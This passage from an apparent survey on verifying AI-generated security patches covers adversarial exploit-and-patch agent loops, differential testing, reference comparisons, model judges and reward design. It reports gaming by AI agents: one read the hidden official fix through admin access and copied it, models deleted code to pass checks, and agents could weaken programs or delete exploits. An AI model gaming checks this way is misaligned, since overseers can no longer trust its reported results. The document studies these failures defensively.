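A language model can attack flaws of this kind because it can write a test for the harmful effect along with the exploit. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. If an archive contained a file named `../escape.txt`, the library wrote it outside the target folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path starts with the folder's path. If the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the name `../target_EVIL/f` leads to `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which starts with the same characters and passes the check. The developers fixed this in 2025 by including the separator `/` in the comparison. Neither attack causes a crash, but a test can check for a file outside the target folder.

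P2Patch uses such exploits in a loop with two agents:

1. The attacking agent receives the flawed source code, the type of weakness and its likely location. It writes a PoV, which must work on the original program.
2. The patching agent edits the program until the PoV fails.
3. The attacking agent looks for a different exploit of the same flaw that works on the patched program.
4. If it finds one, the exploit joins a permanent list and the patching agent tries again. The new patch must stop both this exploit and the first PoV.
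5. When an attack fails, or after four rounds, the system replays every exploit on the list and runs regression tests. Two people then review the patch.

A script runs the exploits and checks whether they succeed, so neither agent can just claim success. The script also undoes any change the attacking agent makes to the program or the patching agent makes to the exploits. Otherwise the attacking agent could win by weakening the program, or the patching agent by deleting the exploits.

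The design resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, a method for constructing programs automatically. A synthesiser proposes a program that works on a finite set of inputs $E$. A verifier then searches all possible inputs $X$ for one on which the program fails, adds it to $E$, and the synthesiser tries again. With $F(P',x)$ again meaning that $P'$ misbehaves on $x$, the two steps are

$$\text{find } P' \text{ with } \neg F(P',x)\ \text{for all } x\in E,\qquad \text{then find } x\in X \text{ with } F(P',x).$$

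In the classical version, the verifier is often a constraint solver, which can end the loop by proving that no such $x$ exists. P2Patch's verifier is a language model with a limited budget, so the loop ends when the model fails to find an exploit. Qi and colleagues had already run a similar loop by hand with GenProg, which produced more wrong patches when they added tests. The method depends on a patch writer that can produce the right fix.

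Iranmanesh and colleagues tested P2Patch on 101 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles. In 41 runs, the attacker got past a patch that had already stopped the first PoV. It found 68 such exploits in total, and its success rate did not fall in later rounds, although few runs got that far. The script rejected exact repeats, but some of the 68 may be the same attack in a different form.

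To score the final patches, the researchers wrote separate PoVs that neither agent saw. Of these, 324 worked on the original program but failed after the developers' official fix. Another 66 still worked after it, like the second attack on plexus-utils. The baseline was a single attempt by the same model without a PoV.

| | Single attempt | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Average share blocked, attacks that the official fix stops | 78.1% | 84.7% |
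| Flaws with all of these attacks blocked | 65 of 101 | 76 of 101 |
| Average share blocked, attacks that the official fix misses | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Flaws with all of these attacks blocked | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Average cost per flaw | $0.45 | $2.09 |

Most of the gain came from the repeated attacks. Giving the patching agent a working PoV raised the first average by 2.7 points, which could be chance, and attacking its patches added another 3.8. For attacks that the official fix misses, the two steps added 5.0 and 15.4 points. The attack rounds did not lower the score for any flaw. The procedure costs more than four times as much as a single attempt. However, the improvement matters most where the developers' fix was incomplete, and a check based on that fix would not have measured it.

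### Reverting the patch

An exploit can stop working for reasons unrelated to the patch. The server may not start because another process is using its port, or the disk may be full. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues guard against this in BugStone-E2E, a system that searches projects for flaws resembling known ones and writes both the exploit and the patch. It applies the patch and runs the exploit, which must fail. It then reverts the patch and reruns the exploit, which must now succeed. If the exploit fails both times, the first failure is no evidence that the patch works. The test requires one more build and one more replay.

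Wu, Eykholt and colleagues also expect the test to catch broken builds, but it can do so only if the build stays broken after the patch is reverted. If a patch introduces a syntax error, the program doesn't compile and the exploit fails. After the revert, the program compiles and the exploit works again, so the patch passes. The build check $B$ is therefore still needed. P2Patch handles this case by classifying build failures, timeouts and missing harnesses as inconclusive and giving the patch no credit.

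The revert test replays only the same exploit. Patch B passes because the exploit's 300-byte packet works only when the patch is removed.

### What a failed attack is worth

The more skilled the attacker, the stronger the evidence a failed attack gives that a patch is correct. Suppose 100 patches pass the basic check and 40 of them are wrong. An attacker who defeats half of the wrong patches leaves 20 wrong among the remaining 80, or 25%. An attacker who defeats one in ten leaves 38% wrong, and one who defeats nine in ten leaves 6%. The $3/n$ bound from random testing doesn't apply here, because an agent's attempts are neither random nor independent.

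The P2Patch results include some failures of this kind. The system accepted patches for 98 flaws, but 22 of those patches failed to stop at least one hidden attack that the official fix stops. The attacker was still finding exploits in the last round of only four of the 101 runs, so for at least 18 of the 22 patches, it found none in that round although a working exploit existed.

In one Java project with a flaw like the one in plexus-utils, the first PoV led the patching agent to repair only one path. The attacker found no way around that patch, even though the single attempt without a PoV had repaired a broader set of paths.

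Using the same model to write and attack patches may make such failures more common, since it can miss the same path in both roles. It also makes the results harder to interpret. Across the four models that Iranmanesh and colleagues tested, the attacker defeated a patch in 31% to 47% of runs, but a low rate could mean strong patches or a weak attacker. Using the same attacker against every patching model would distinguish between these explanations.

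Patch C would pass even if the attacker were perfect. Repeated attacks may favour such patches, because each new exploit is another case that a precise repair might miss, while an early return stops them all.

The AI Cyber Challenge used both rules and functional tests to prevent this. DARPA banned what it called "Superman defenses", such as fixing a double free by removing every call to `free`. It also banned patches that hide a crash from the sanitizer, for example by moving the vulnerable code into a separate process. Both bans depend on people reviewing the patches.

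P2Patch also relies on reviewers. With Haiku 4.5, they rejected only one of the 99 patches that had passed every automatic check. With GPT-5.6-luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, they rejected 26 of 92. Some of those 26 may not have deleted any functionality, because the reviewers' criteria also covered other faults, such as weakened security checks.

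## Checking that intended behaviour survives

Repeated attacks cannot expose patch C. Catching it requires ordinary inputs and a way to determine how the program should respond to them.

Even strong agents often write patches like this. Team Atlanta read all 630 patches from its 2026 comparison by hand and found that 145 were wrong despite passing the build, the project's tests and the PoV replay. The most common fault was altered or broken functionality, with 55 entries, compared with 38 for symptom fixes. For example, several agents added a correct null check but also an early return that skipped the rest of the function's work.

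### Comparing the patched program with the original

The original program is flawed, but it does what its users expect on most inputs, so a tester can use it as an oracle. The original and patched programs should behave alike on any input that does not trigger the flaw, and differential testing looks for such inputs on which they differ.

Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DeepDiff*, turn this into a set of definitions. With $F(P,x)$ again meaning that program $P$ crashes or violates a sanitizer rule on input $x$, the benign inputs are those that the original handles without either:

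$$H=\{x\in X:\ \neg F(P,x)\}.$$

Let $\mathrm{Obs}(P,x)$ be whatever the tester can observe when $P$ runs on $x$. A witness input for a patch is an $x\in H$ with

$$\mathrm{Obs}(P,x)\neq\mathrm{Obs}(P',x),$$

and a patch is functionally divergent if a witness exists. One witness establishes divergence, but a search that finds none covers only the inputs it tried.

An echo packet of 200 bytes is a witness for patch C, since the original server replies to it and the patched one does not. The tester does not need a test for echo packets or a correct patch to compare with. Patches A and B have no witness, because patch A changes nothing for packets of up to 256 bytes and patch B changes only how the server handles the 300-byte packet that crashes the original. The comparison therefore accepts patch B, so the check must also include attacks.

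A less obvious mistake would be `if (len >= 256) return -1;`, which rejects a valid packet of exactly 256 bytes. A tester who picks 300 valid lengths at random misses it 31% of the time, but one who deliberately tries lengths on both sides of the limit finds it at once.

Sarker and Lahiri describe a real flaw that resembles the echo server. OpenSC, a smart card library, converted a name to a number and used the number as an array index without checking that it was in range. The conversion function returns zero when it succeeds, but one wrong patch treated zero as a failure, so it rejected every valid name along with the PoV. The patched code built and passed the project's tests, but any valid name is a witness that the patch breaks intended behaviour, because the original code creates a file for that name and the patched code doesn't.

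DeepDiff's method for finding witnesses starts with the PoV, which already reaches the right part of the program. The simplest version changes two neighbouring bytes of the PoV at a time and keeps the variants that no longer crash the original program. Another gives a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) the harness, the patched code and the crash report and asks it for benign inputs. In the most elaborate version, the model first reads the original and patched code and describes an input on which they should behave differently, with the path it would take through each. A second agent then constructs that input, and a script runs it.

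The script compares the values that the affected function assigns to its variables, ignoring memory addresses and the order of the assignments. `handle_echo` contains no assignments, so such a comparison would probably record nothing in either version and miss patch C. Comparing the server's replies would catch it.

Sarker and Lahiri built their test set from developers' fixes for 118 memory errors. They made small semantic changes to the fixes, such as negating a condition or shifting a limit by one, which produced 251 wrong patches that still stopped the PoV. The set also includes 134 patches that are the developers' own or equivalent to them.

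| Source of the inputs | Wrong patches flagged | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Changing bytes of the PoV | 10% | 6% |
| Model with the code and crash report | 46% | 16% |
| Model's predicted differences, tried on the patch they concern | 64% | 18% |
| The same, counting only predictions with strong evidence | 62% | 13% |
| Model's predicted differences, tried on every patch for the flaw | 71% | 30% |

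Running the inputs and flagging only new crashes and failed builds, without comparing behaviour, caught 6% of the wrong patches, so nearly all of the gain comes from the comparison.

If 40 of 100 accepted patches are wrong, a check that flags 64% of wrong patches and 18% of correct ones would leave about 64 patches, of which 23% (about 14) are wrong. Requiring strong evidence would leave the same share of wrong patches but discard three fewer correct ones. The results may differ for patches from real agents, whose mistakes are not small slips in an otherwise correct fix. Some of the wrong patches that DeepDiff missed may resemble patch B, which no benign input can expose.

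Better engineering won't remove most of the false alarms. In another OpenSC flaw, the program should have stopped when a call returned a negative error code, but it tested for zero instead. When the call returned zero, the program released a record and then used it. The developers corrected the test, which fixed the crash at zero and also made the program stop on errors it used to ignore. Those errors never crashed the original, so the comparison flags the official fix. Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29% of the false alarms to weaknesses in their comparison, and they recommend treating a witness as a question for a developer.

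PATCH-SIM, an older method that compares how executions change after a repair, has the same problem. Wu and colleagues report that it kept all 29 correct patches in one sample of machine-written repairs but rejected 16 of 194 developer-written patches, because valid repairs can change how a program runs.

### Comparing with a reference patch

Comparing a patch with the original program doesn't show how the patch should handle inputs that used to crash the program. In the PHP `range()` case, the repair tool's patch raises an error only on calls that crashed the old interpreter, so none of those calls is benign and no witness exists. A corrected program returns ten numbers for `range(9.9, '0')`, so comparing the tool's patch with that program exposes the mistake.

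Working patches rarely match the text of the reference patch. *AgenticRepair* (2026) describes a repair tool that submitted 298 patches on SEC-bench, none identical to the developers'. On average, only 12% of the lines changed by either the tool's patch or the developers' patch were changed by both.

In April 2025, Meta released AutoPatchBench, a benchmark that compares behaviour in this way. It contains 136 C and C++ flaws found by fuzzing, each with a developers' fix that passed a fuzzing test. After the build and the PoV replay, the benchmark's script fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes through the harness that found the flaw. It then runs inputs from fuzzing through both the patched program and the version with the developers' fix, and compares their internal states in a debugger.

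The model may have patched a different function from the developers, so the script first finds a point where the two patched versions can be compared. If the developers changed `read_header`, the model changed `read_field`, and `parse_file` calls both, the script traces the calls back to `parse_file` and compares its arguments, local variables and return value. It runs each input three times and leaves out values that vary between runs.

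Meta tested several models on the 113 easier flaws, whose cause lies in a single function. All of them produced patches that built and stopped the PoV for around 60% of the flaws, but only 5% to 11% also passed the fuzzing and the comparison. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate fell from 61.1% (69 flaws) to 5.3% (6 flaws). The drop was partly due to the patch generator, which could change only functions in the stack trace and retried until the PoV stopped working, without running the project's tests. Meta noticed that the models "cheated" more often, for example by deleting code, when asked to retry within the same conversation.

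Security experts then reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the fuzzing.

| | Comparison accepts | Comparison rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 5 | 0 |
| Experts reject | 7 | 32 |

The comparison caught 32 of the 39 wrong patches, but seven of the 12 it accepted were wrong, because only five of the 44 patches were correct. It rejected none of those five, but five is too few to say much. By the formula for clean runs, the true false-rejection rate could still be as high as 45%.

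A larger study of Java patches, described by Wu and colleagues, gives a better estimate. It ran random inputs through 638 patches and the developers' fixes, and caught 274 of the 381 patches that earlier reviewers had labelled wrong. It also flagged 16 of the 257 labelled correct, but ten of those turned out to be wrong on re-examination. That leaves six false alarms among 247 correct patches, about 2%.

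The gap between stopping the PoV and matching a reference is smaller in newer results. The agents that Shen and colleagues tested stopped the PoV 1.83 times as often as they solved the task, while in Meta's test the ratio was at least five. The agents are far more capable than Meta's simple generator, but PatchBench also compares only the programs' output, not their internal state, so a patch has fewer ways to fail.

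Reference comparison can be used to score benchmarks and training runs on old flaws, but not to decide whether to ship a repair for a new flaw, because no correct patch exists yet. An old reference may also be incomplete, as P2Patch showed by attacking official fixes, and the comparison then penalises a more complete patch.

### Fix tests as held-out evidence

The maintainers' fix tests have the same limit, but they check only the results the maintainers chose to assert, so a patch that stores its data differently can still pass. In PVBench, these tests rejected 42% of the patches that had passed the basic check. They also rarely pass a patch that a PoV replay would reject, which happened in only one of the 734 results Le, Shi and Xing recorded.

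The value of withheld tests depends on keeping them and their results from the repair tool until it has chosen its final patch. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with older models in which the tool revised its patches against tests that a model had written. Before revision, 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the model-written tests, but 50 of those failed the withheld tests. After revision, 251 passed, but 64 of those failed the withheld tests. Revision thus raised the number of passing patches by 22 and the number of wrong patches among them by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13.

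Agents can also read the official fix and its tests if they have access to the files. In an early version of Le, Shi and Xing's setup, the agent had administrator rights and access to a folder that held both. On one PHP flaw, its first six actions all accessed that folder, and the patch it wrote was identical to the official one. The researchers now give the agent and the scoring script separate folders and delete the project's version history.

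### Tests that reject correct patches

Fix tests can be too strict, like the Exiv2 test in PVBench that required an exact error message. The best-documented examples come from benchmarks of ordinary software tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

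In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular implementation. One task asked for the code analysis tool pylint to show Python's type hints in its diagrams. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A solution that shows the type hints correctly but names its function differently fails at the import, before any test runs.

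In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description never mentioned. For example, one change to SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function fixed three separate issues and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

OpenAI looked only at problems that a model had failed, so we can't infer much from the 59.4% about the other 362. If those were all sound, the faulty problems would still be 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research institute, earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the whole set was invalid. The estimates probably differ partly because one organization defined invalid problems more strictly than the other.

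A narrow test favours a model that has seen the official fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the problem description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the name from the release notes of Django, the web framework involved.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that advice later in 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 of them, and a separate group of engineers, five per task, confirmed 249. Where the agents had named a type of fault, the engineers' judgement overlapped with it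 in 74% of cases.

Some tests were also too lenient. For 9.4% of the tasks in the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that an incomplete solution could pass, but the agents reported this for only 4.1%. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory.

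Tests in security benchmarks can also follow particular patches too closely. The *PATCHEVAL* team released revised tests for 230 vulnerabilities in July 2026 because some of the originals, taken from the projects' own regression tests, had this problem. Adding tests can make it worse. Wu and colleagues report that when researchers strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, 53 of the 500 tasks received new tests that depended on details of the reference patch. The researchers found these only by inspecting every task, and then rewrote or removed them.

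A false rejection is harder to notice than a false acceptance, because people rarely examine a patch that scored 0 unless they already suspect the test. One easy precaution is to run each new test against several patches that reviewers have judged correct, preferably with different designs, and to discard or rewrite any test that rejects one of them.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge a patch without a reference and without building the program. Its verdict is a prediction, so it may accept a bad patch or reject a good one.

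Sarker and Lahiri had Claude Opus 4.6 check their 385 patches by reading the code without running it. It flagged 79% of the wrong patches and 19% of the correct ones, which is better than any version of the check that ran the programs. Perhaps the record of variable assignments misses changes that a reader can see. The model had to support each claim with the lines and branches that the input would follow through both versions of the program. The researchers noticed that it reported faults that didn't exist much more often without this requirement. When they counted a patch as wrong only if the model found at least 12 differences, they flagged no correct patches but only 16% of the wrong ones.

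The model's predictions can also be tested by running both versions. They led to 2,898 inputs that ran cleanly on the original program, and 65% of those made the two versions behave differently. A reward script could require a run that shows a difference before acting on the model's prediction.

Team Atlanta gave its judge, GPT-5.3 Codex, the easier task of picking the patch most likely to be correct from three to ten candidates for the same flaw, all of which had passed the automatic checks. On flaws where at least one patch was wrong, the patches it picked did better than any single agent's for almost every group size and tied with the best agent's for the rest. Groups of three worked best on average. Seeing a clean repair beside a clumsy one seems to help the judge, but this method can't be used to check a lone patch, and if every patch is wrong, the judge still has to pick one.

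Judges that score single patches vary in how well they agree with experts. The grader in 1Password's study reportedly disagreed with the researchers' review about a third of the time. Wu and colleagues also cite a test of nine correctness checkers, including trained classifiers, on 1,988 patches from the repair tool PraPR. The classifiers did worse than in their developers' original tests. Only 83 of the patches were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 96% of the time. An accuracy figure therefore means little without separate error rates for correct and wrong patches.

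Experts also disagree. In a study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Each patch received five judgements, and all five agreed on only 118 patches (62%). The developers did not maintain the software, and its maintainers might have settled some of the other 71 patches.

### What a proof settles

A proof covers all inputs at once, so it can replace sampling. For a security patch there are two statements to prove, one about safety and one about preserved behaviour:

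$$\forall x\in X:\ \neg F(P',x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\forall x\in H:\ \mathrm{Obs}(P',x)=\mathrm{Obs}(P,x).$$

The second proof for patch A is also short. If `len` is 256 or less, the new line does nothing and the rest of the code is unchanged. An SMT solver, a kind of constraint solver, can do such reasoning automatically. It would also find a packet length that overflows patch B's server, such as 301, and a benign packet that patch C handles differently from the original code, like the 200-byte packet.

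Real programs are much harder to check. Meta points out that program equivalence is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair of programs. Practical tools give up on some programs or limit how many times a loop may run, in which case the result covers only short executions. Sarker and Lahiri also cite earlier methods that verify whether a fix preserves the assertions in the code. The echo function contains no assertions, so patch C would pass this check.

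Both statements can be true of a wrong patch. If the protocol allows packets of up to 1,024 bytes, patch A refuses some valid packets. But every valid packet it refuses crashed the original program, so none counts as benign and both statements hold. The `range()` patch also appears to satisfy both, since it stops the type confusion and changes only calls that used to crash. To rule out these patches, somebody has to add the missing requirement, for example that the server must echo any packet of up to 1,024 bytes. Most programs have no written specification that detailed.

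The definition of $F$ can also be incomplete. If it covers only crashes and sanitizer errors, a request that shows one customer another's invoices counts as benign, so a correct fix for that flaw violates the second statement.

### What CodeMender runs

Google DeepMind's repair agent, CodeMender, uses most of these checks together. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) lists static analysis, fuzzing, differential testing and SMT solvers among the agent's tools. A language model also reviews the differences between the original and modified code for regressions, and another tool uses a model to judge whether the two are functionally equivalent. If it finds a functional difference, the agent revises its patch. Human researchers review every patch that passes before submitting it. In its first six months, the project contributed 72 security fixes to open-source software.

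The announcement does not report an error rate for any of these checks or the number of patches the reviewers rejected. The judge's approval is also weaker evidence once the agent has revised its patch in response to earlier objections, just as passing a test is weaker evidence when the repair tool has already seen that test.

CodeMender also adds annotations to existing C code that make the compiler insert bounds checks. Its developers applied them to parts of libwebp, an image library with a heap overflow that attackers had used to break into iPhones. In the annotated code, the checks stop most overflows whatever image an attacker sends, so nobody has to find the images that would trigger them. But a wrong annotation could make the program stop on a valid image, and detecting that still requires running ordinary images through the old and new versions and comparing the results.

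## How repair models have been rewarded in training

An agent like CodeMender can run many checks on each patch, but a training run may have to score hundreds of thousands of patches, so trainers have often chosen rewards that take less compute and are less accurate. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 on reinforcement learning for programming tasks and sorts the rewards into three families. Some use the result of compiling and running the code, some compare the output with a known good answer, and some come from a model trained to judge quality. Execution is the most common signal overall, but the vulnerability repair systems in the survey rely on the other two families.

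### Test results as the reward

Researchers who train models to fix ordinary bugs can usually run the code. In *Repair-R1*, Hu, Xie and Zhang (2025) trained three small Qwen models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, to fix short programs. They took correct solutions from four collections of programming exercises and contest problems, asked GPT-4o for at least ten broken versions of each, and kept the versions that failed the existing tests. This produced 5,421 bugs for training and 1,358 for evaluation, with no exercise in both sets.

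For each bug, the model writes some tests and then a patch $a$. With $f(t,a)=1$ if $a$ passes test $t$ and 0 otherwise, the reward for the patch is the share of the reference tests $T$ that it passes:

$$R_{\text{repair}}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} f(t,a).$$

The model also earns a reward for its own $n$ tests. A test counts if the correct program $G$ passes it and the buggy program $B$ fails it:

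$$R_{\text{test}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(t_i,G)\,\bigl(1-f(t_i,B)\bigr).$$

CyberGym evaluates PoVs in much the same way, and both rules depend on the fixed program being correct. A third reward covers format and syntax, and the three rewards have equal weight. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each task and makes an answer more likely if it scored above the group's average.

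The table shows the share of held-out bugs that the smallest and largest models fixed on two of the four collections. HumanEval contains short exercises, and CodeForces contains contest problems.

| Model and collection | Before training | Trained to copy correct fixes | Repair reward | Repair and test rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, HumanEval | 33.0% | 23.2% | 75.0% | 81.3% |
| 1.5 billion, CodeForces | 4.8% | 16.8% | 44.1% | 46.7% |
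| 4 billion, HumanEval | 83.9% | 66.1% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| 4 billion, CodeForces | 35.2% | 54.7% | 51.8% | 54.2% |

Adding the test reward improved repair in 11 of 12 comparisons, by at most 6.3 percentage points, and the weakest model gained most. Training models to copy correct fixes worked about as well as reinforcement learning for the largest model on CodeForces, but it made all three models worse on HumanEval, which supplied only a small part of the training data. A patch counts as a fix if it passes the reference tests, so these results don't measure how many fixes are wrong in ways those tests miss.

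A reward based on the share of tests passed would not suit security patches. If a trainer added the PoV to PHP's roughly 18,700 regression tests, an empty patch would score 0.99995, and a patch that removed the flaw but broke two tests would score lower. The basic check multiplies its terms instead, so both patches would get 0.

However, multiplying makes successes rare. *BoostAPR* (2026) describes this problem for ordinary bugs, where a patch either passes all the tests or fails, with no partial credit. If a model fixes a hard flaw in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. All eight then score 0, and GRPO has no information about which patch was better. *BoostAPR* trains on SWE-Gym, a collection of real GitHub issues with environments for running the code. It trains two reward models in advance and uses them to guide the reinforcement learning.

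### A model that predicts the test result

Running tests can be too slow for training even when the programs are short. *RePair* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used Python submissions to programming contests, with tests for each problem. Checking 1.2 million of them once, at about four seconds each, would take 1,364 CPU-hours. The bigger problem during training is that the GPUs wait while the CPUs decode each program, run it and send back the result. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model to predict how good a program was from its text.

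The reward model learned from pairs of programs for the same problem, ranked by what happened when they ran:

$$\text{accepted}>\text{wrong format}>\text{wrong answer}=\text{too slow}=\text{too much memory}>\text{does not compile}>\text{crashes}.$$

If $y_w$ is the better program of a pair, $y_l$ the worse one and $r$ the reward model's score, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\bigr),$$

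where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the better program scores much higher.

The repair model, based on the 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoderBase, edits a program in several steps. The reward for a step from $x_i$ to $x_{i+1}$ is the change in the program's score, $r(x_{i+1})-r(x_i)$, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Over a chain of edits, the score changes add up to the last score minus the first, so the model gains nothing by breaking a program and repairing it again.

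The final model fixed 44.3% of programs on the first attempt, compared with 36.3% for a version trained only to copy fixes in one step. GPT-3.5, a much larger commercial model, fixed 46.4%. The evaluation ran the repaired programs on hidden tests, so the gain reflects more than higher scores from the reward model. Adding feedback from the reward model without the intermediate steps raised the 36.3% rate only to 37.3%, and adding the intermediate steps without feedback lowered it to 20.4%.

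The ranking would work badly for security patches. A program that crashes ranks below one that gives a wrong answer, so a patch that turns a crash into a wrong answer, as patch C does in the echo server, counts as an improvement. The reward model would also have to distinguish patch A from patch B, which differ by a few characters, without results from running either.

### Why vulnerability repair has mostly avoided the basic check

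*SeCuRepair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for not running security patches in training, which is that the large collections of real vulnerabilities lack working builds and tests. BigVul, one of the most widely used, pairs vulnerable C and C++ functions with their fixed versions. These pairs are enough to compare a new patch with the developers' patch, but the basic check also needs the whole project at the right version, a compiler and libraries that still build it, a harness, and an input that triggers the flaw.

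Preparing all this takes a lot of work for each vulnerability, which helps explain why even Vul4C covers only 23 products. Hu and colleagues, who built Vul4C, also found that some earlier evaluations of repair tools did not test the patches at all, and that machine-learning tools lacked rigorous evaluation methods.

Time is the other obstacle. If building a C project and running its tests takes five minutes, scoring 1,024 patches takes 85 processor-hours. Trainers can spread that work over many processors, but they need to repeat it for every model update, and a training run may have thousands. Yang and colleagues also call execution feedback "brittle in practice".

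### Similarity to the developers' patch

A similarity reward needs only a vulnerable function and its fixed version. Two systems from 2024, PairCode and SecRepair, combine CodeBLEU with BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* lists both as examples of a misaligned proxy.

A small example shows how badly such a score can go wrong. The following lines release a block of memory and then read from it:

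```c
free(s);
log_id(s->id);
```

Suppose the developers' fix swaps the two lines, so that the program reads the number before it releases the memory. Another correct fix copies the number first: `int id = s->id; free(s); log_id(id);`. If every name and symbol counts as a token, BLEU gives the following scores against the developers' version.

| Code | Flaw removed? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | no | 0.83 |
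| Copies the number first | yes | 0.44 |

The unchanged code scores almost twice as high as the correct patch because it contains the same two lines in the wrong order. In reinforcement learning, this would push the model towards leaving the flaw in place. Comparing only the changed lines would penalise the empty patch, but a fix that looks different would still score badly.

Some trainers have also rewarded patches for ordinary issues by their similarity to the developers' patches, even though such issues can often be tested. SWE-RL, for example, does this without running the patch. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) notes this weakness, but also that a diff-similarity reward lets models learn from real project histories with few resources.

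### Comparing structure instead of text

SeCuRepair, from October 2025, tries to reward patches that do the same thing in different words. A patch scores 0 if a parser can't read it. Otherwise its reward is the mean of four similarities to the developers' version:

$$R=\tfrac14\bigl(\mathrm{BLEU}+\mathrm{Sim}_{\mathrm{AST}}+\mathrm{Sim}_{\mathrm{DFG}}+\mathrm{Sim}_{\mathrm{CFG}}\bigr).$$

The syntax score is the share of the reference's syntax-tree fragments that also appear in the patch. The data-flow score is the same share for data dependencies. A data dependency exists, for example, when one statement uses a value that another computes. The control-flow score measures how similar the possible orders of execution are in the patch and the reference. Comparing two control-flow graphs exactly would be too slow, so the method describes each statement by its neighbours in the graph, repeats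 this a few times and compares the resulting descriptions.

Most of these also fail on the memory example, where the order of the two calls makes the program vulnerable but barely changes the reward. The pointer `s` flows into both calls in either order, so the data-flow score doesn't change. Both versions make the two calls without branching, so their control-flow graphs have the same shape. All the syntax-tree fragments match except the enclosing block.

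The syntax and data-flow scores also divide by the size of the reference, so they measure how much of the developers' version is present and are mostly unaffected by what the model has added. A patch with the right check followed by an unnecessary early return would lose little on these two scores. BLEU penalizes extra text, but it makes up only a quarter of the reward.

Yang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on explanations and patches written by GPT-5 mini, keeping only patches similar to the developers'. Then they applied GRPO with the similarity reward, starting with functions whose fixes changed one or two separate places and adding harder ones in stages. They evaluated the model on BigVul and on 1,554 pairs from another collection, PrimeVul, with no project appearing in both training and evaluation. The figures are CodeBLEU scores out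 of 100.

| System | BigVul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|
| VulMaster, an earlier repair model | 26.3 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o | 25.9 | 23.4 |
| SeCuRepair before reinforcement learning | 29.6 | 25.9 |
| SeCuRepair after reinforcement learning | 36.1 | 31.3 |

Reinforcement learning clearly raised the CodeBLEU score, but this is weak evidence of better repair because the model was trained on nearly the same measure. CodeBLEU consists mostly of text, syntax and data-flow similarity, which are also three of the four parts of the reward. Yang and colleagues list the reliance on such metrics in both the reward and the evaluation as a limitation.

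Other evidence does suggest that SeCuRepair learned more than surface patterns. Renaming a local variable in each function, which leaves the function's behaviour unchanged, lowered VulMaster's CodeBLEU by 14.8% and SeCuRepair's by 3.4%. The earlier models' scores also dropped by 21% to 30% when they could no longer train on functions from the projects in the evaluation.

Four security experts also rated 309 patches from each system on a five-point scale for how close they came in meaning to the developers' fix. The experts didn't know which system had written each patch. They gave 58% of SeCuRepair's patches at least 3 points, which the researchers call a workable draft, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 20% for VulMaster. But only 55 of SeCuRepair's patches (18%) got 4 or 5 points, and GPT-4o had nearly as many (50). Nobody replayed a PoV against these patches, so it isn't known how many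 would have stopped the attack.

### Learned verifiers

The reward can also come from a model that has learned to judge whether a patch fixes the flaw, so the patch need not resemble the developers'. Vul-R2 (2025) is a Qwen-based model that writes explanations and patches for C and C++ code. It learns first from examples with reasoning, then through reinforcement learning. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* describes the second stage as using "verifiable rewards", which usually means deterministic checks such as running tests. But *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* classes the reward as a learned verifier, so a patch's score is a prediction that it works.

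Yang and colleagues rejected this approach for SeCuRepair because earlier work had shown that even leading models often can't distinguish a vulnerable function from its patched version. Judges have improved since then, but at the error rates Sarker and Lahiri measured for Claude Opus 4.6, half of the rewarded patches would still be wrong if the model in training wrote a correct patch 20% of the time. The model could also learn to write wrong patches that the judge accepts, a risk that fixed rules share to a lesser degree.

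A learned verifier can work better as a supplement to execution, depending on how the trainer combines the scores. A weighted sum is the most common method, but it can let a wrong patch beat a correct one. Give the basic check weight $w$ and similarity weight $1-w$. A wrong patch that fails the check but has similarity $s_w$ outscores a correct one with similarity $s_c$ whenever

$$(1-w)(s_w-s_c)>w.$$

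With similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, this happens if $w$ is below 0.375. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends counting the secondary score only after the execution check has passed. The system Posterior-GRPO does this when it rewards the quality of a model's reasoning.

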